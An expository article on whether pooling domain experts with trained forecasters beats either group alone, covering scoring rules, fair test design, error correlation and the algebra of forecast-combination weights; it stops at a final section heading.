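# Does Combining Domain Experts with Trained Forecasters Beat Either Group Alone?

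## Who the two groups are and what a fair test compares

Judgmental forecasting means asking people, instead of a statistical model, how likely a future event is or how large some future quantity will be. Governments, companies and researchers use it when data are thin or the situation is new, as in the first weeks of an epidemic. Domain experts have training and work experience in the subject of the question. Trained forecasters have shown, or learned, skill at giving accurate probabilities across many subjects, and often have no special knowledge of the one at hand. Since the two groups plausibly know different things, combining their forecasts could improve accuracy. But it is hard to establish whether the combination is more accurate than the better group alone, in large part because of how researchers choose participants and score forecasts.

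### How people get into each group

People usually count as domain experts because of their credentials. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) followed a typical procedure to recruit the 339 experts on artificial intelligence for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They approached highly cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. The computer scientists who joined had a median of 7,100 citations. None of these criteria concerns forecasting, and a researcher can be highly cited without ever having made a numerical forecast that was later scored.

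Trained forecasters are selected on their forecasting scores. The best-known group came out of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. Some then took a 45-minute module on probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates where they could. After the first season, the project named the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five teams of 12. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), it selected them only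 on their rank at the end of a season, which generally lasted about nine months and featured over 100 questions.

The superforecasters' scores did not fall back toward the average in the second season, as they should have if the group had qualified by luck. But by then the superforecasters were also working together in elite teams, so their later scores reflect teamwork as well as talent.

People can now also become superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. In *Who are the Superforecasters?*, the company explains that it runs an open website with more than 100,000 users, whose top performers can qualify to join a professional network of nearly 200. Murphy and colleagues recruited the 60 superforecasters on their AI panel through this company.

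A generalist can bring to a technical question a relevant fact that an expert in the subject might never look up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, superforecaster Dan Mayland describes forecasting when AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. He read the prize rules and found that the awarding institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. He could therefore put the chance for 2027 at 2% without judging any mathematics.

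The groups overlap. Almost two thirds of the tournament's entrants had some postgraduate training, and a superforecaster with a doctorate in biology is a domain expert when forecasting an epidemic but a generalist when forecasting an election. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, report in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) that people who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best in one disease-forecasting contest. Such people complicate any comparison because they may already combine the knowledge and skill that a mixed pool gets from different people, and they will improve the results of whichever group a study puts them in.

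The label "expert" can also be misleading. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that language models still did worse than "a group of experts", but these experts were top forecasters, not specialists in the questions' subjects.

### Scoring a probability

A single probability forecast is almost never clearly right or wrong. Even when a forecaster is right to give events a 75% chance, about a quarter of them won't happen. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and average the scores.

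The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 75% scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it does not. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, score the same forecast as 0.125 when the event happens, because they also add the squared gap for the "no" side. Their scores run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so for yes/no questions they have to be halved before comparing them with scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

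On either scale honesty pays. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q. By the forecaster's own lights the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The leftover term p(1 − p) is noise that even a perfect knowledge of the odds cannot remove. It comes to 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.01 for a one-in-a-hundred event, so anyone who answers only near-certain questions will have a lovely average score.

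Calibration is a narrower measure. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But calibration is not enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who correctly gives half the days a 10% chance of rain and the other half a 50% chance is just as well calibrated but has a better score, 0.17.

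The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. The 75% forecast scores −0.29 if the event happens and −1.39 if it does not. The log score also works for a probability density over a quantity such as next month's case count. It penalizes extreme errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Being wrong at 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the log penalty, moving the score from −2.30 to −4.61. Being wrong at 100% gives a log score of negative infinity.

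Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that their main results held under both rules. Results will not always hold when the measures differ more. *Predicting Experimental Results*, a study of forecasts about experiments, found that academic experts did better than non-experts as a group, but not when accuracy meant ranking the treatments correctly. Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the data can therefore choose one that favors a particular group.

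### Four claims that sound alike

Reports that "combining helped" can mean quite different things. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 50% and 70%, two trained forecasters give it 85% and 95%, and the event happens. The experts' average is 60%, the forecasters' average is 90%, and the average of all four is 75%, which has a Brier score of 0.0625.

| What the mixed pool is up against | Brier score | Result for the mixed pool |
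|---|---|---|
| The average individual | 0.091 | wins |
| The average of the two groups' scores | 0.085 | wins |
| The weaker group (here the experts) | 0.160 | wins |
| The better group (here the forecasters) | 0.010 | loses |

The three wins were never in doubt. Squared error grows faster than the gap itself, so an average of forecasts can never score worse than the average of their scores. And the average of two scores can never be worse than the worse of the two. The same goes for the log score. So if a study takes a plain average of two equally large groups and announces that it beat the typical participant, or the weaker group, it has reported arithmetic. (With medians, or with averages that researchers have pushed toward 0 or 1, the guarantee lapses, but a win of this kind is still a low bar.)

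Of the four claims, only the claim that the mixed pool beats the better group answers whether it beats either group alone. On a single yes/no question, a plain average cannot beat the better group, because it always lies between the two groups' forecasts. It can do so only over several questions, with each group closer to the outcome on some of them.

Much of the writing on the "wisdom of crowds" makes the easier comparison, between a crowd and its average member. Davis-Stober and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, point out that earlier definitions of the effect mostly used this comparison. Someone who doesn't know in advance which group will be more accurate might reasonably accept a pool that is sure to beat the average of the two, as insurance against choosing the worse group. But people often advertise this insurance as a gain in accuracy over the best available source.

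### What a fair test holds equal

For every question, a fair test produces one forecast from experts alone, one from trained forecasters alone and one from a mixed pool. The three groups should differ only in their membership, which is hard to achieve.

The two groups have to answer the same questions, because even a forecaster who knows an event's true probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which varies from question to question. Participants in the Good Judgment Project chose which questions to answer, so the researchers had to standardise scores within each question to correct for differences in difficulty.

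The dates on which forecasts are made matter at least as much. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues broke down second-year scores by when people made their forecasts, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. On their 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in a question's first week and 0.07 in its last. Untrained people working alone went from 0.46 to 0.26, so in the final week they were about as accurate as superforecasters had been in the first. Collecting one group's forecasts a few weeks after the other's can therefore erase or create the whole difference between them.

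A fair test must aggregate both groups' forecasts the same way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. In its retrospective, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about 1 standard deviation over individual performance, while the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations. Since the aggregation method can affect accuracy several times as much as the choice of group, giving one group a better formula could determine which group wins. The famous claim that amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30% has this defect. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, concede that no directly comparable data on superforecasters and the analysts exist.

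A fair test also has to account for the size of the crowd, the problem most specific to mixed pools. Suppose five experts estimate a quantity, each typically off by 20 units, with independent errors. Their average will typically be off by 20/√5, or about 9. Now add five trained forecasters who are equally accurate, also with independent errors, but have no distinctive knowledge or skill. The average of all ten will typically be off by about 6. The mixed pool beats either group of five, but adding five more experts instead would have produced the same improvement.

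Real errors are not independent, so real gains are smaller, but they follow the same pattern. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* found that accuracy improved with the number of forecasters, most visibly when there were fewer than ten and only slowly beyond about ten. A later analysis on Metaculus cites an estimate that each doubling of the number of forecasters lowers the average Brier score by 0.012. These are correlations, and questions that attract many forecasters may differ from those that don't, but they suggest that the danger is greatest for small panels, which most of the literature on experts uses. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, reviewed 53 articles and found that over half combined forecasts from fewer than ten experts. A fair test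 compares panels of equal size, such as ten experts, ten forecasters, and five of each. Where the groups are larger, researchers can draw many random panels of equal size and average the results.

Finally, the test needs enough questions with known answers. If the mixed pool is truly better than the better group by 0.01 Brier points on average, and the difference varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes 400 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. A true gap of 0.03 would need about 45. Few studies have close to 400 questions. Simulations in *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) showed that even 64 matches were too few to identify the best forecasters in a contest. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had outcomes for 38 of its 172 questions when the institute scored it. Only 22 of McAndrew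 and colleagues' 53 articles scored their forecasts with a formal metric. The others, such as one that forecast rainfall over the next million years, often had no outcomes to score against.

Effort is harder to equalise. On the AI panel, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert 44, though the experts earned twice as much for a full year's participation. If the superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may explain part of the difference. Diligence is arguably part of what makes a trained forecaster, and a buyer of forecasts may not need to separate it from skill, but anyone explaining why pooling works does.

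### What the 2022 review found

Leech and Yagudin reviewed studies comparing the two groups in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly little evidence comparing forecasters with experts, and much of it was poor. In some studies the experts had goals other than accuracy, and others had too few experts to make a good pool. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, unpublished at the time, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an edge of about 3%.

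They also reread Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Its main experiment compared specialists with other specialists working outside their own area. Tetlock called the second group "dilettantes" and defined the word only in the last appendix. Many people, Leech included, had remembered the book as showing that top generalists match experts.

None of this shows that experts are better. Leech and Yagudin put the probability that expertise brings significant returns in complex fields such as machine learning at only 40%. In their 2023 follow-up for IFP, a think tank, they still lean toward a small advantage for the best forecasters, but note that studies often fail to control for crowd size, whether both groups answered the same questions, and how often they updated their forecasts. They also suggest that "Ensembles are likely the best of all". That may well be right, but they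 base it on the general record of teams and crowds, and cite no study that compared a mixed pool of experts and forecasters with each group alone.

In a comment on the 2022 review, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies the review cited had no superforecasters in them, so they could hardly settle how superforecasters compare with anyone. He also argued for combining the two groups rather than ranking them: "the Boolean is 'and' as much as possible to get the best results." Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, though recommending a combination is a more modest claim than saying that amateurs beat professionals. Hatch linked to articles on combining the two groups, but the comment itself gave no scores for a mixed pool.

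## Why an average of two groups can beat both, and when it cannot

An average of two groups' forecasts beats the better group only if the groups disagree enough to make up for the difference in their accuracy. A little algebra shows how much disagreement is needed, and that a plain average can do worse than the better group even when each group knows something the other doesn't.

### What disagreement is worth

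Suppose the experts forecast a, the trained forecasters forecast b, and the outcome turns out to be y. Multiplying out the squares gives

((a + b)/2 − y)² = ½[(a − y)² + (b − y)²] − ¼(a − b)².

The left side is the squared error of the average. On the right, the first term is the mean of the two groups' squared errors, and the second is a quarter of the squared gap between their forecasts. The second term can only reduce the error, so the average never scores worse than the mean of the two groups' scores, and it scores better whenever their forecasts differ.

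*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1995) derives the general version, for a weighted average of any number of predictors. Its predictors were neural networks, but the derivation also works for people. Outside machine learning, the identity is better known as the Diversity Prediction Theorem, a name given by the social scientist Scott Page.

The disagreement term doesn't contain y. Anyone who has both sets of forecasts can therefore work out, before a single question resolves, the most that averaging could gain. Write A for the better group's mean squared error over many questions, B for the worse group's, and D for the mean squared gap between their forecasts. The pool scores

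(A + B)/2 − D/4,

which is lower than A only if D is more than twice B − A. Even when the groups are equally accurate, the pool improves on them by D/4 and no more.

The gain is small unless the groups' forecasts are far apart. If they differ by 10 percentage points on every question, D is 0.01. Averaging can then improve the Brier score by at most 0.0025, and the average no longer beats the better group once the other group's score is 0.005 worse. A gain this small is hard to detect. When both groups are near 50%, replacing the better group's forecast with the average changes the score on each question by about 0.05, up or down, so a gain of 0.0025 would need about 1,600 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. With a difference of 30 points, the maximum gain is 0.0225, which is much easier to detect.

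The exact split holds for squared error. *Combining Predictors* describes a similar split for logarithmic error, but that split applies to a logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of probabilities instead of the probabilities.

### Taking turns on yes/no questions

Since a plain average can't beat the closer group on any single yes/no question, a gain over both has to come from their taking turns at being closer. Here are two pairs of questions, with every event happening:

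| | Experts' forecasts | Forecasters' forecasts | Experts' Brier score | Forecasters' Brier score | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups take turns | 0.9, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| One group is always closer | 0.6, then 0.5 | 0.9, then 0.8 | 0.205 | 0.025 | 0.0925 |

In the first pair, each group forecasts 0.9 on one question, which is nearly right, and 0.5 on the other. The average is 0.7 on both questions, which scores better overall than one forecast of 0.9 and one of 0.5. In the second pair, the trained forecasters are closer on both questions, and averaging their forecasts with the experts' nearly quadruples the error. The groups differ by 0.3 on each question, so D is 0.09. Because their scores are 0.18 apart, D would have to exceed 0.36 for the average to beat the trained forecasters alone.

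The groups can also take turns beating the average by luck. Suppose one group gives heads a 40% chance on every toss of a fair coin and the other gives it 60%. One group beats the average on every toss: after heads, the 60% forecast scores 0.16 and the average forecast scores 0.25. Over many tosses, though, each group's mean score approaches 0.26, while the average forecast's stays at 0.25. The average forecast does better because the two forecasts lie on opposite sides of the true probability, so their errors cancel. A single toss can't show this, which is another reason a handful of resolved questions is weak evidence of whether pooling works.

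Two groups may take turns being more accurate, for reasons other than luck, because they know or assume different things. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either. They argued that the worse-looking forecast, which people usually discard, nearly always contains some independent information. It may draw on facts that the other forecast left out, or it may assume a different relationship between the same facts. For example, an epidemiologist may know that hospitals report late over a holiday when a generalist does not. Two people who see the same case counts may still disagree because one assumes exponential growth and the other assumes that growth will level off. Bates and Granger warned that combining forecasts does not always improve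 on the better one, particularly when they differ in their assumptions. This is plausible because one assumption may be worse on nearly every question.

### Bracketing a quantity

Two groups' forecasts of a quantity, such as next month's case count, can fall on opposite sides of the true value. Larrick and Soll (2006) call this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. If the true count is 100 and the groups forecast 90 and 120, their average of 105 is closer than either forecast. If they forecast 110 and 130, both are too high, and their average of 120 is further off than the 110.

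Bracketing matters most when researchers score forecasts by absolute error, the plain distance from the truth. If both forecasts are on the same side, the average's absolute error is exactly the mean of the two errors, so averaging neither helps nor hurts compared with picking one at random. If the two ever bracket the truth, averaging must come out ahead of the average judge. (Squared error is more generous. It penalizes the larger miss so heavily that averaging helps even without bracketing.)

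In Larrick and Soll's experiments, many participants thought that averaging two people's estimates would be no more accurate than relying on a typical one of them, whether they were reasoning from summary data, from specific cases or in the abstract. They made this mistake less often when the two people's estimates more often fell on opposite sides of the truth.

Even when two forecasts bracket the truth, with one too low and the other too high, their average can be less accurate than the better forecast. If the true count is 100 and the forecasts are 90 and 150, the average is 120, which misses by twice as much as the better forecast. On any one question, the average beats both forecasts only if they bracket the truth and the worse one misses by less than three times as much as the better one.

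A yes/no outcome is always 0 or 1, so two probabilities can never bracket it, meaning fall on either side of it. An average can therefore beat both groups on a single question about a count or date, but on yes/no questions it can do so only across many questions. Two groups are more likely to bracket the truth when their errors are independent, which is why Larrick, Mannes and Soll, in *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, treat independence as the basis of crowd wisdom.

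### How much worse the second group can be

Over a long series of questions, whether a plain average beats the better group depends only on two numbers. The first is k, the worse group's root-mean-square error (the square root of its mean squared error) divided by the better group's. The second is the error correlation ρ, the mean product of the two groups' errors divided by the product of their root-mean-square errors. Unlike an ordinary correlation, ρ is calculated without first subtracting each group's average error, so a bias that both groups share raises it.

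Let the better group's root-mean-square error be 1. The average's mean squared error is then

(1 + k² + 2ρk)/4.

This is below 1 when k² + 2ρk − 3 < 0, and solving the quadratic gives

k < √(ρ² + 3) − ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | Largest k at which averaging still helps | The same limit as extra mean squared error | Cut in squared error if the groups are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 200% | 50% |
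| 0.5 | 1.30 | 70% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 23% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 11% | 5% |

High correlation between the two groups' errors reduces the most that averaging can gain, and it means a smaller gap in accuracy between the groups is enough to eliminate that gain. If the errors are independent, the average beats the better group as long as the worse group's mean squared error is less than three times as large. At a correlation of 0.8, the worse group's mean squared error can be only 23% higher before the average loses its advantage.

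*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reaches the same limit of three for a person deciding how to use one adviser's estimate, assuming both have independent, unbiased errors. It also summarises an earlier model by Soll and Larrick, in which choosing the better judge beats averaging when the difference in ability is large and easy to spot. Choosing does better still when the two judges share a systematic bias.

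Suppose both groups overshoot by 10 units on average, and each also makes independent random errors of about 10 units. Each group then has a root-mean-square error of 14.1. Their average still overshoots by 10, and its error is 12.2. The ordinary correlation between their errors is zero, and using it would give an error of 10 for the average because it leaves out the shared bias. With the bias included, ρ is 0.5, which gives the correct 12.2. If one group overshot by 10 and the other undershot by 10, the biases would cancel and the average's error would fall to 7.1. Pooling experts who expect too much with generalists who expect too little could therefore work very well, provided their biases really do point in opposite directions.

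Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, writes that negatively related errors would be ideal but that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, "and often highly so". Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, attributes this to forecasters' use of similar data and models. Experts and trained forecasters may well be less alike than two economists with the same training, but they read many of the same news reports and official statistics.

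On yes/no questions ρ can't be negative, because both groups' forecasts are always too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. Chance raises ρ further. In the coin example the groups' misjudgements are exactly opposite, yet ρ is 0.92, because most of each group's error comes from the randomness of the coin toss. A high ρ on yes/no questions is therefore weak evidence that two groups think alike. Comparing D with the gap in scores gives the same answer about whether the pool beats both groups, and is easier to interpret.

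The comparisons above are with the better group, which may be identifiable only in hindsight. In the second pair of yes/no questions, someone choosing a group in advance would need to pick the right one more than 62.5% of the time to beat the plain average. Davis-Stober and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the chances of picking each member of a crowd, some weighted average fixed in advance does at least as well in expected squared error as picking a single member. They conclude that a weighted average is almost always preferable to selecting the best member, unless one can identify that member with certainty. Their result allows unequal weights, which can preserve a gain that a plain average would lose. But Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero.

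### Replacing members instead of adding them

The limit on k comes from comparing the combined pool with each group alone, so the pool has more people than either group. A fair test would keep the number of people fixed by starting with n people from one group, replacing half of them with members of the other, and measuring how the error of the average changes.

Assume that everyone is equally accurate alone, with mean squared error σ². Let the errors of two people in the same group have correlation ρ_w, and those of two people in different groups ρ_b. An average of n people from one group has mean squared error

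(σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ_w].

The 1 stands for each person's own error and the rest for what that person shares with n − 1 colleagues. After the replacement, each person has n/2 − 1 colleagues from the same group and n/2 from the other, so the mean squared error becomes

(σ²/n)[1 + (n/2 − 1)ρ_w + (n/2)ρ_b].

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

σ²(ρ_w − ρ_b)/2.

Mixing the groups cuts the squared error by half the difference between the within-group and between-group correlations, times the error variance of an individual. This reduction is the same whether the panel has ten people or a thousand. If people's errors are as correlated with the other group's as with their own group's, mixing does not reduce the error, and adding the second group can help only by making the panel larger.

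Suppose individual forecasts typically miss by 20 units, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each group and 0.4 between groups. The average of ten experts' forecasts would typically miss by 16.0 units, while the average from five experts and five trained forecasters would miss by 14.7. Even an unlimited number of experts would miss by 15.5, more than the mixed panel, because averaging cannot remove the error they all share.

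Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, estimated the within-group part of this calculation using data from 1968 to 2023 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey with about 40 participants in recent decades. They also proved that the formula for a single group holds for the average panel of a given size even when forecasters differ, provided σ² is the average error variance and ρ_w is the average covariance divided by σ².

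The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At the shortest horizon, averaging five forecasters cut the squared error of growth forecasts by 16%, and averaging fifteen cut it by 18%. For inflation, the cuts were 34% and 39%. Diebold and colleagues conclude that averaging five to ten forecasters provides most of the benefit.

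Adding more economists would therefore barely help, but adding a different group might. If the second group's members were individually as accurate as the economists, and their errors had the same correlation with each other (0.8 for growth) but a correlation of only 0.6 with the economists' errors, a large crowd drawn half from each group would have 12.5% less squared error than a large crowd of economists. If the correlation between the groups were 0.75, the reduction would be about 3%. The survey has no comparison group of generalists, so we can't tell from it which correlation is more realistic.

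Most comparisons of experts and forecasters use group averages, whose errors are more correlated than those of individual members of the two groups. Averaging within a group removes each person's private errors and leaves the shared ones. For two large groups, the correlation between the averages approaches ρ_b/ρ_w, where ρ_b is the correlation between the errors of members of different groups and ρ_w is the correlation between those of members of the same group. If ρ_b is 0.6 and ρ_w is 0.8, the correlation between the averages is about 0.75.

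When individuals in one group are more accurate than those in the other, the best mix depends on the size of the panel. This is because, as Käso shows, the squared error of an average of ten forecasts includes only 10% of the average individual error variance but 90% of the average covariance between errors. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) conclude that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in small groups, while the type whose members' errors have the least in common should dominate in large ones.

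In a hypothetical example, a single expert has a mean squared error of 300 and a single generalist 500, but the covariance between two experts' errors is 200 and that between two generalists' errors is 100. Averaging three people from either group gives a squared error of 233. With twenty people in each group, the experts' average has a squared error of 205 and the generalists' 120. Two studies could therefore recruit from the same populations and reach opposite conclusions about which group is better because one used pairs and the other used panels of twenty.

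### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, which people who favour mixed groups often cite under the slogan "diversity trumps ability", doesn't directly concern averages of forecasts. It is about groups of problem-solvers searching for the best solution to a problem, each taking over where another gets stuck. It is also less general than the slogan. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the result depends on assumptions unrelated to diversity or ability, such as a population that contains clones of each problem-solver. With enough clones, a team of the top performers can consist of copies of one person, who can't help each other. The paper gives counterexamples that arise when some of these assumptions are dropped, and proves a revised theorem in which ability trumps diversity.

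Page's other theorem, the identity for squared error, is harder to fault as mathematics, but it doesn't imply that more disagreement means less error. If two people both give 90% to an event that happens, their average has a Brier score of 0.01. If someone who says 10% replaces one of them, the disagreement term rises from 0 to 0.16, but the mean of the individual scores rises from 0.01 to 0.41, so the average's score worsens to 0.25. For a replacement to help, the mean squared gap D has to grow by more than four times as much as the mean individual error.

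Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but on the condition that individual errors must not increase. Their experiment shows how hard that condition is to meet. They trained five networks to approximate a simple wave from 200 examples, and held back a different set of examples from each network to make the networks disagree more. This also gave each network less to learn from. Holding back 40 examples from each left the error of the average no lower than holding back none. In other set-ups, holding back examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes did not.

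A crowd can sometimes benefit from more varied judgments even if its members are less accurate on average. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that in large groups, difference and accuracy trade off linearly. Davis-Stober and colleagues likewise show that the most useful person to add to a crowd can be a less skilled candidate whose judgments differ from everyone else's. This supports adding a group of generalists to a panel of specialists even if the generalists are somewhat less accurate, but only up to a limit that has to be estimated from data on their errors.

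Different labels are a poor substitute for such data. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* used simulations and surveys to reach the conclusion in its title. A small, socially diverse crowd does better only if people's social identity predicts their judgments at least moderately well. The same reasoning applies to professional identity. If the experts and trained forecasters start from the same published base rate and adjust it for the same news, knowing someone's group will hardly help predict their forecast, and a mixed panel will perform much like a panel of either group.

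People can also hold different evidence without disagreeing, and a plain average then wastes it. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine drawing a coin from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. An observer who sees it land heads once should give a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed one. If two observers saw the same toss, their combined forecast should still be 2/3. But if each saw a different toss of the coin and both tosses came up heads, the combined forecast should be 4/5. The observers report 2/3 in both cases, so D is zero and averaging gains nothing. No weighted average can reach 4/5, because it lies outside the range of the individual forecasts. Reaching it requires extremizing, and someone has to judge how much of the two observers' evidence overlaps.

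## How to weight and combine the two groups' forecasts

A combined forecast can be more accurate than both groups' forecasts or less accurate than the better group's, depending on the rule for combining them. One option is a plain average. Good records of past errors make it possible to give the more accurate group extra weight, and knowing how much evidence the groups share can sometimes justify a forecast more extreme than either group's.

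### The best weights if the errors were known

Let the better group's root-mean-square error again be 1 and the weaker group's k, with error correlation ρ. If the weaker group's forecast gets weight w and the better group's gets 1 − w, the pool's mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w²k² + 2w(1 − w)ρk.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal weight that Bates and Granger derived in 1969:

w = (1 − ρk)/(1 + k² − 2ρk).

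The denominator is proportional to D, the mean squared gap between the two groups' forecasts, so it is positive whenever the forecasts differ, and the sign of w depends on the numerator. The weaker group's weight is positive only if ρ, the correlation between the two groups' errors, is less than 1/k, the ratio of the better group's error to the weaker group's.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and k is 1.5. A plain average has a mean squared error of 1.19, which is worse than the better group's 1. But the ratio of the better group's error to the weaker group's is 0.67, which is above ρ, so the weaker group should still get some weight. The formula gives it 14%, which lowers the pool's mean squared error to 0.96. A study that tested only the plain average would report that pooling failed, even though the weighted pool beats the better group alone.

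When the correlation is higher than the ratio, the optimal weight is negative. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine*, explain why this can make sense. If both groups tend to miss in the same direction and the weaker group misses by more, the gap between their forecasts shows which way to correct the better one. In the extreme case where the weaker group always misses by exactly twice as much, forecasts of 110 and 120 imply that the truth is 100, which is the result of putting a weight of 2 on the 110 and −1 on the 120.

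With real data, a small mistake in the estimated correlation can greatly change these weights, so researchers usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that a cutoff tuned to the data can do better. In the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, this approach improved on equal weights by up to 20% for GDP growth and by more than 20% for unemployment.

### Why equal weights often win anyway

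Nobody knows k and ρ in advance, and estimating them adds error. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes a "forecast combination puzzle" in which simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should in theory be better. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still lists the poor practical performance of Bates and Granger's weights as a problem to solve. Part of the explanation, from *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), is that estimating the weight can only add noise when two forecasts deserve equal weight.

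A little more algebra shows how long a record has to be before estimation pays. Using a weight that is off by δ adds δ²D to the pool's squared error, so equal weights cost (w − ½)²D. Estimating w by regression from n independent resolved questions costs about M/n, where M is the squared error at the best weights. Estimation therefore beats equal weights only if n is greater than about

M / [(w − ½)²D].

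Suppose the best possible pool would have a Brier score of 0.15 and the ideal weights are 70% and 30%. If the groups' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, it takes about 375 resolved questions for estimated weights to match the accuracy of equal weights, and perfect weights would improve the score by only 0.0004. If the forecasts typically differ by 30 points, about 42 questions are enough. Since few studies have hundreds of resolved questions, equal weights are a sensible default unless the groups disagree a lot and one is clearly more accurate.

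The calculation also assumes that the groups' relative accuracy will not change, but it may. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, studied forecasts that modelling teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the source of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's official forecasts. They compared equal weights with a "trained" method that picked the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the best of these more weight.

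During development, from July 2020 to April 2021, training the weights improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. The method then stayed unchanged for new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. It still improved forecasts of deaths, but did worse than equal weights on cases. In Europe, it did worse than equal weights on both.

A few teams consistently forecast deaths well, probably because recent case counts help predict deaths. For cases, a model's past accuracy was a poor guide to its future accuracy. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The trained method raised that model's weight just as the wave began to wane. The model kept predicting growth, and within weeks it had the worst score. Ray and colleagues found, in hindsight, that capping each model's weight at 20% or 30% would have made the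 case forecasts much better.

These were competing models rather than experts and generalists, but a panel could easily have the same problem if, for example, specialists do best while a trend continues and generalists do best when it breaks.

### Counting people or counting groups

"Equal weights" is ambiguous when the groups differ in size. The AI panel described earlier has 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, so the experts get 85% of the weight if every person counts equally, but half if each group does.

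Suppose everyone is equally accurate alone, and errors have correlation ρ_w within each group and ρ_b between groups. With n experts and m trained forecasters, the ideal ratio of the experts' total weight to the forecasters' is

[(ρ_w − ρ_b) + (1 − ρ_w)/m] / [(ρ_w − ρ_b) + (1 − ρ_w)/n].

If the two correlations are equal, the ratio is n/m, and every person should get the same weight. If errors are more correlated within groups than between them, the ratio approaches 1 as both groups grow. With correlations of 0.6 within groups and 0.4 between them, the AI panel's experts should get 51% of the weight. At the same correlations, 50 experts combined with five forecasters should get 57%, compared with 91% by headcount. This is consistent with Diebold and colleagues' finding that, among economists, extra members of the same group add little after the first five or ten.

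A pooled median can give the smaller group even less influence. Suppose all 60 superforecasters give lower forecasts than any of the 339 experts. The median of all 399 forecasts is then the 140th lowest expert forecast, at about the experts' 41st percentile. The median stays there whether the superforecasters' forecasts are slightly lower or a hundred times lower. Someone who wants the groups to count equally should take each group's median and average the two.

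### Medians, means and wild answers

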